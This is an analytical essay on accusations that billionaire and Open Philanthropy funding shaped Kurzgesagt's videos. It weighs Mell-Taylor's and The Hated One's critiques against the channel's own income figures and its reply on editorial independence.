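The writer Alex Mell-Taylor published a detailed criticism of Kurzgesagt's politics, *The Inescapable Neoliberal Bias Behind 'Kurzgesagt — In a Nutshell'* (2021), on 23 December, the same month as the channel's first contract with Open Philanthropy. Mell-Taylor reposted the essay on 12 January 2022, and the online magazine An Injustice! also published it.

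Mell-Taylor didn't mention Open Philanthropy, and the videos in the essay all came out before the contract could have paid for them, so the essay can't show what Open Philanthropy's money did. But a critic already thought the channel's views suited billionaires, which counts against the idea that the contracts created this outlook.

### Mell-Taylor's case

Mell-Taylor praised Kurzgesagt's research and animation but argued that the channel presents a political philosophy as plain science. Mell-Taylor called this philosophy neoliberalism, a belief in free markets, deregulation and lower government spending.

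In a video on overpopulation in Africa, for example, Kurzgesagt argues that education, health care and contraception reduce poverty. It cites Bangladesh, where fewer children died and more grew up to be "productive adults". Mell-Taylor objected that Kurzgesagt treated economic growth as the goal and ignored how societies share out resources and what imperial powers took from them.

In a video about alien civilisations, Kurzgesagt says that the most successful humans were competitive, greedy for resources and expansionist, so aliens who took over their own planet probably are too. Mell-Taylor fairly replied that human societies have varied too much to support such a claim about people, let alone aliens. Kurzgesagt later imagined people settling 100 billion stars in "The Last Human", but it already saw expansion as the normal path for an advanced civilisation and didn't need a longtermist funder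 like Open Philanthropy to suggest it.

Mell-Taylor's other main example is "Can YOU Fix Climate Change?" Kurzgesagt mentions calls to abandon capitalism but soon moves on, saying that no political system has become truly sustainable. The narrator ends by telling viewers to vote at the ballot box and with their wallets. The sponsor was Bill Gates's blog, Gates Notes, which was advertising his book on climate change. Mell-Taylor pointed out that Gates recommends many of the same solutions in the book. But "neoliberal" is a poor label here, because in the passage Mell-Taylor quotes, Gates wants governments to spend more on research that companies won't fund.

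Mell-Taylor didn't think Gates dictated any of this. The Gates Foundation's 2015 grant of $570,000 led to at least seven videos, including the one on Africa, but Mell-Taylor thought it more likely that Gates and the studio's founder, Philipp Dettmer, shared a philosophy. Mell-Taylor called the result a "positive feedback loop" in which rich donors reward the channel for views they already like, giving it a financial reason not to offend them. This charge is more careful than an accusation of bribery and much harder to refute, because it could be true even if both sides were completely sincere.

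### The Hated One's $7 million

In December 2022, a YouTuber called The Hated One made a harsher accusation in a video titled "How Kurzgesagt Cooks Propaganda For Billionaires". The video's description, written by the YouTuber, called Kurzgesagt "a major tool for propaganda of their billionaire sponsors". The YouTuber estimated that the channel had received $7 million from billionaires' funds, twice the estimated total of $3.5 million from its supporters on Patreon, a crowdfunding site.

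The public records at the time didn't quite add up to $7 million. The description links to the Gates grant and the two Open Philanthropy contracts then public, which total $6.2 million or $6.4 million, depending on which of Open Philanthropy's dollar conversions is used. The remaining $600,000 to $800,000 might be rounding, or an allowance for deals with no published price, such as the Gates Notes sponsorship. The 2023 contract later raised the documented total to about $8 million, more than the channel's estimate.

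Kurzgesagt probably hadn't received all of this money by December 2022 either, because the first Open Philanthropy contract still had a year to run. If about half of that contract was unpaid, and the funder had paid for the short clips in full, the total received was about $5 million, still well above the Patreon estimate.

About 91% of the documented money came from Open Philanthropy, but most of The Hated One's sources are about other subjects. The video description has the first half of the source list (43 links), and a pinned comment has the rest. Only two of the 43 links lead to Open Philanthropy. Many of the others are about the Gates Foundation, poverty statistics, Gates's energy investments, and carbon capture (trapping carbon dioxide from industry or the air). None of the articles in the list is about AI.

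The links go from Kurzgesagt's own funding to the funding of Our World in Data, a website that publishes global statistics, and then to a series of articles disputing optimistic claims about poverty. This order suggests that The Hated One was arguing that donors such as Gates can influence the channel through the sources it uses. In its later AI video, Kurzgesagt acknowledged a similar overlap by marking the sources that Open Philanthropy had funded.

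The climate links pair a $1 billion energy fund led by Gates with doubts about carbon removal. An investor in a technology could profit if a popular video made it look promising. That would be an ordinary financial conflict of interest, and the same charge against Open Philanthropy would need separate evidence.

In *How Kurzgesagt Cooks #Propaganda For Billionaires*, a post with almost the same title as the video, the social media user saiv46 repeated the estimate and claimed that billionaires had turned a Munich studio with five employees into a "multi-million-dollar media powerhouse" with dozens. Gates's $570,000 could have made a big difference to a studio of five people. Open Philanthropy's money came too late to do the same, since Kurzgesagt already had over 17 million subscribers when Mell-Taylor wrote about it in December 2021.

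### AI in the accusations

No named critic seems to have argued that Open Philanthropy's money shaped Kurzgesagt's treatment of AI. The nearest thing is an anonymous Community Note, a comment that users of the social network X can propose to add context to a post. Its writer said that Kurzgesagt had received $2.8 million from "a heavily pro AI pause organization", meaning Open Philanthropy. Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2024) preserves the note's text.

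Another user rated the note as helpful on 7 August 2024, the day after "A.I. – Humanity's Final Invention?" came out, so the note's writer was probably responding to that video. A single rating doesn't show that X ever displayed the note to the public. The writer was right that Open Philanthropy had paid Kurzgesagt, but cited only the first contract and didn't explain how the money affected the video.

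The description of the funder is also doubtful. Open Philanthropy had funded OpenAI, and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic, another leading AI developer, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). Committed supporters of a pause would be unlikely to back these companies, although Open Philanthropy's and Moskovitz's views may have changed since.

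Moskovitz's investment could support a different accusation, though nobody seems to have made it about Kurzgesagt. A critic could argue that frightening videos about AI help Anthropic, which has a reputation for caution. This would be the closest equivalent to the charge about Gates and carbon capture. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and others accuse AI safety advocates of promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic. But public alarm could just as easily lead to rules that hurt the company.

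Some people suspect a different funder. A forum user called corbin shared a response to videos about AI by Kurzgesagt, SciShow and Kyle Hill, and said its maker was "busy hunting for whoever is paying" Kurzgesagt and SciShow. After looking into it for a few minutes, corbin suggested that ControlAI, a British non-profit that campaigns about the dangers of AI, had funded at least some of the videos. ControlAI did sponsor an episode of SciShow, but corbin offered no evidence that it had paid Kurzgesagt.

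### Kurzgesagt's answer

Kurzgesagt replied to The Hated One in a statement on Reddit on 23 January 2023. It said that 65% of its income from 2020 to 2022 had come from viewers, through merchandise, Patreon and Google's payments for advertising on its videos, and 24% from sponsorships and grants from companies and institutions. Kurzgesagt also said that it did all its research in-house, treated data sceptically and always gave its sources. It added that no sponsor or donor had any editorial influence, and that every deal it had signed included this as a condition.

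Describing advertising income as money from viewers is generous, because advertisers pay it. Still, it comes from many companies and depends on people watching, so no single donor controls it. The two shares add up to 89%. The other 11% may include income from films the studio makes for companies. Mell-Taylor names Audi and the security firm BitDefender among its clients.

Kurzgesagt said it was using Open Philanthropy's money to translate videos and make content for TikTok. Both uses match the funder's records, but Open Philanthropy was also paying for new videos on its own themes.

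An explanation that mentions only translation and TikTok makes the money sound like help with reaching more people. It leaves out the new videos, the part of the deal that most needed explaining to anyone worried about influence. Kurzgesagt wasn't hiding those videos, since it had credited Open Philanthropy on "The Last Human" almost seven months earlier.

The Hated One answered the statement on Reddit and added links to both texts at the top of the video's description.

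### How both sets of figures can be right

The Hated One's account and Kurzgesagt's don't contradict each other. The Hated One estimated totals for the channel's whole history and compared money from billionaires with money from Patreon alone. Kurzgesagt gave shares of its income over three years, and its figure for income from viewers included merchandise and advertising.

The contracts and the channel's percentages allow a rough estimate of its total income. If Open Philanthropy paid the first contract in equal monthly instalments from December 2021, and paid for all the short clips in 2022, Kurzgesagt received about €3.97 million by the end of 2022. If this money was part of the 24%, total income over the three years was at least €3.97 million divided by 0.24, or about €16.5 million. The total was probably higher, because the 24% also included money from Brilliant and every other sponsor.

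| | If Open Philanthropy provided all of the 24% | If it provided half of the 24% |
|---|---|---|
| Total income, 2020–2022 | €16.5 million | €33.0 million |
| Income from viewers (65%) | €10.7 million | €21.5 million |
| Average income per year | €5.5 million | €11.0 million |
| Open Philanthropy's share of 2022 income, if income was the same every year | about 70% | about 35% |

Even the lower total is plausible. It is about €79,000 a year for each of the studio's roughly seventy staff. Viewers would also have provided well over twice as much as Open Philanthropy, so Kurzgesagt could truthfully say that most of its money came from its audience. But this minimum depends heavily on when the payments were made, and would fall to about €10 million if the contract for short clips also ran for two years.

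The last row of the table shows a weakness in the channel's reply. Kurzgesagt averaged its income over three years, but almost all of Open Philanthropy's money would have arrived in the third, so the channel could have depended on this funder much more in 2022 than the 24% suggests. Its income probably grew over the period, which would make the 2022 shares smaller than those in the table, but the average would still hide the peak. The peak matters because a studio that has hired people for a large contract has a reason to want another.

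The period also excludes the 2015 Gates grant, so the percentages aren't evidence against the claim that a billionaire's money helped build the studio in its early years.

### Control of the script and choice of subject

If the contracts ban editorial influence, as the channel says, Kurzgesagt could refuse a demand to change a script without risking its fee. Neither side seems to have published the contracts, so outsiders cannot check whether they contain such a ban.

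Even under a strict ban on editorial influence, Open Philanthropy could affect Kurzgesagt's choice of topics by paying for videos on effective altruism and leaving all the writing to Kurzgesagt. Everything Kurzgesagt said about editorial influence could therefore be true even if its funders affected which subjects it covered.

Donors to ordinary schools can also change what children learn without needing any say in how teachers teach it. The physics blogger 4 gravitons remembers learning the recorder in elementary school because a wealthy donor who thought music education was important had given the school the instruments.

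Some AI safety groups now make such conditions explicit. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley, California, that required online creators to devote 60% of their output to AI's impact on society. Videos about job losses counted towards the quota, as did videos about catastrophe. The newspaper also quotes Hank Green, who made the SciShow episode with ControlAI, as leaning towards the view that "it's silly to think AI would kill us". Green evidently took money to cover a subject without adopting the sponsor's beliefs. His view is weaker evidence about the episode itself, since presenters can keep their doubts out of a sponsored script.

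Doing the research in-house doesn't guarantee a balanced video either. In 2019, Kurzgesagt announced that it was removing a popular 2015 video about addiction, made with the journalist Johann Hari. It admitted that it had presented one argument as fact and hadn't considered other theories. The episode shows that a collaborator's views can dominate a script, but also that the channel is willing to correct itself in public.

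Mell-Taylor argued that Kurzgesagt has a financial interest in not offending its backers. No contract term can stop a studio from considering future funding, and Open Philanthropy did fund the channel again in 2023. But the channel's income from viewers gives it a reason to resist its backers' influence. If nearly two thirds of its money depends on people who trust its videos, a reputation for selling conclusions could cost it more than losing one sponsor.

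The main counterargument is that the videos may overlap with Open Philanthropy's priorities because the funder chose a channel that already shared its interests. Kurzgesagt openly looks for like-minded sponsors, and its interest in these subjects predates the first contract.

The channel's reply is a good answer to the charge that billionaires bought its opinions, but a weaker answer to Mell-Taylor, who assumed from the start that the opinions were sincere. Mell-Taylor pointed out that Gates wasn't funding PhilosophyTube, a channel much more critical of the rich. Donors who support only channels whose views they like can help those channels make more videos in more languages. This can change what the public watches even if no creator's beliefs change.
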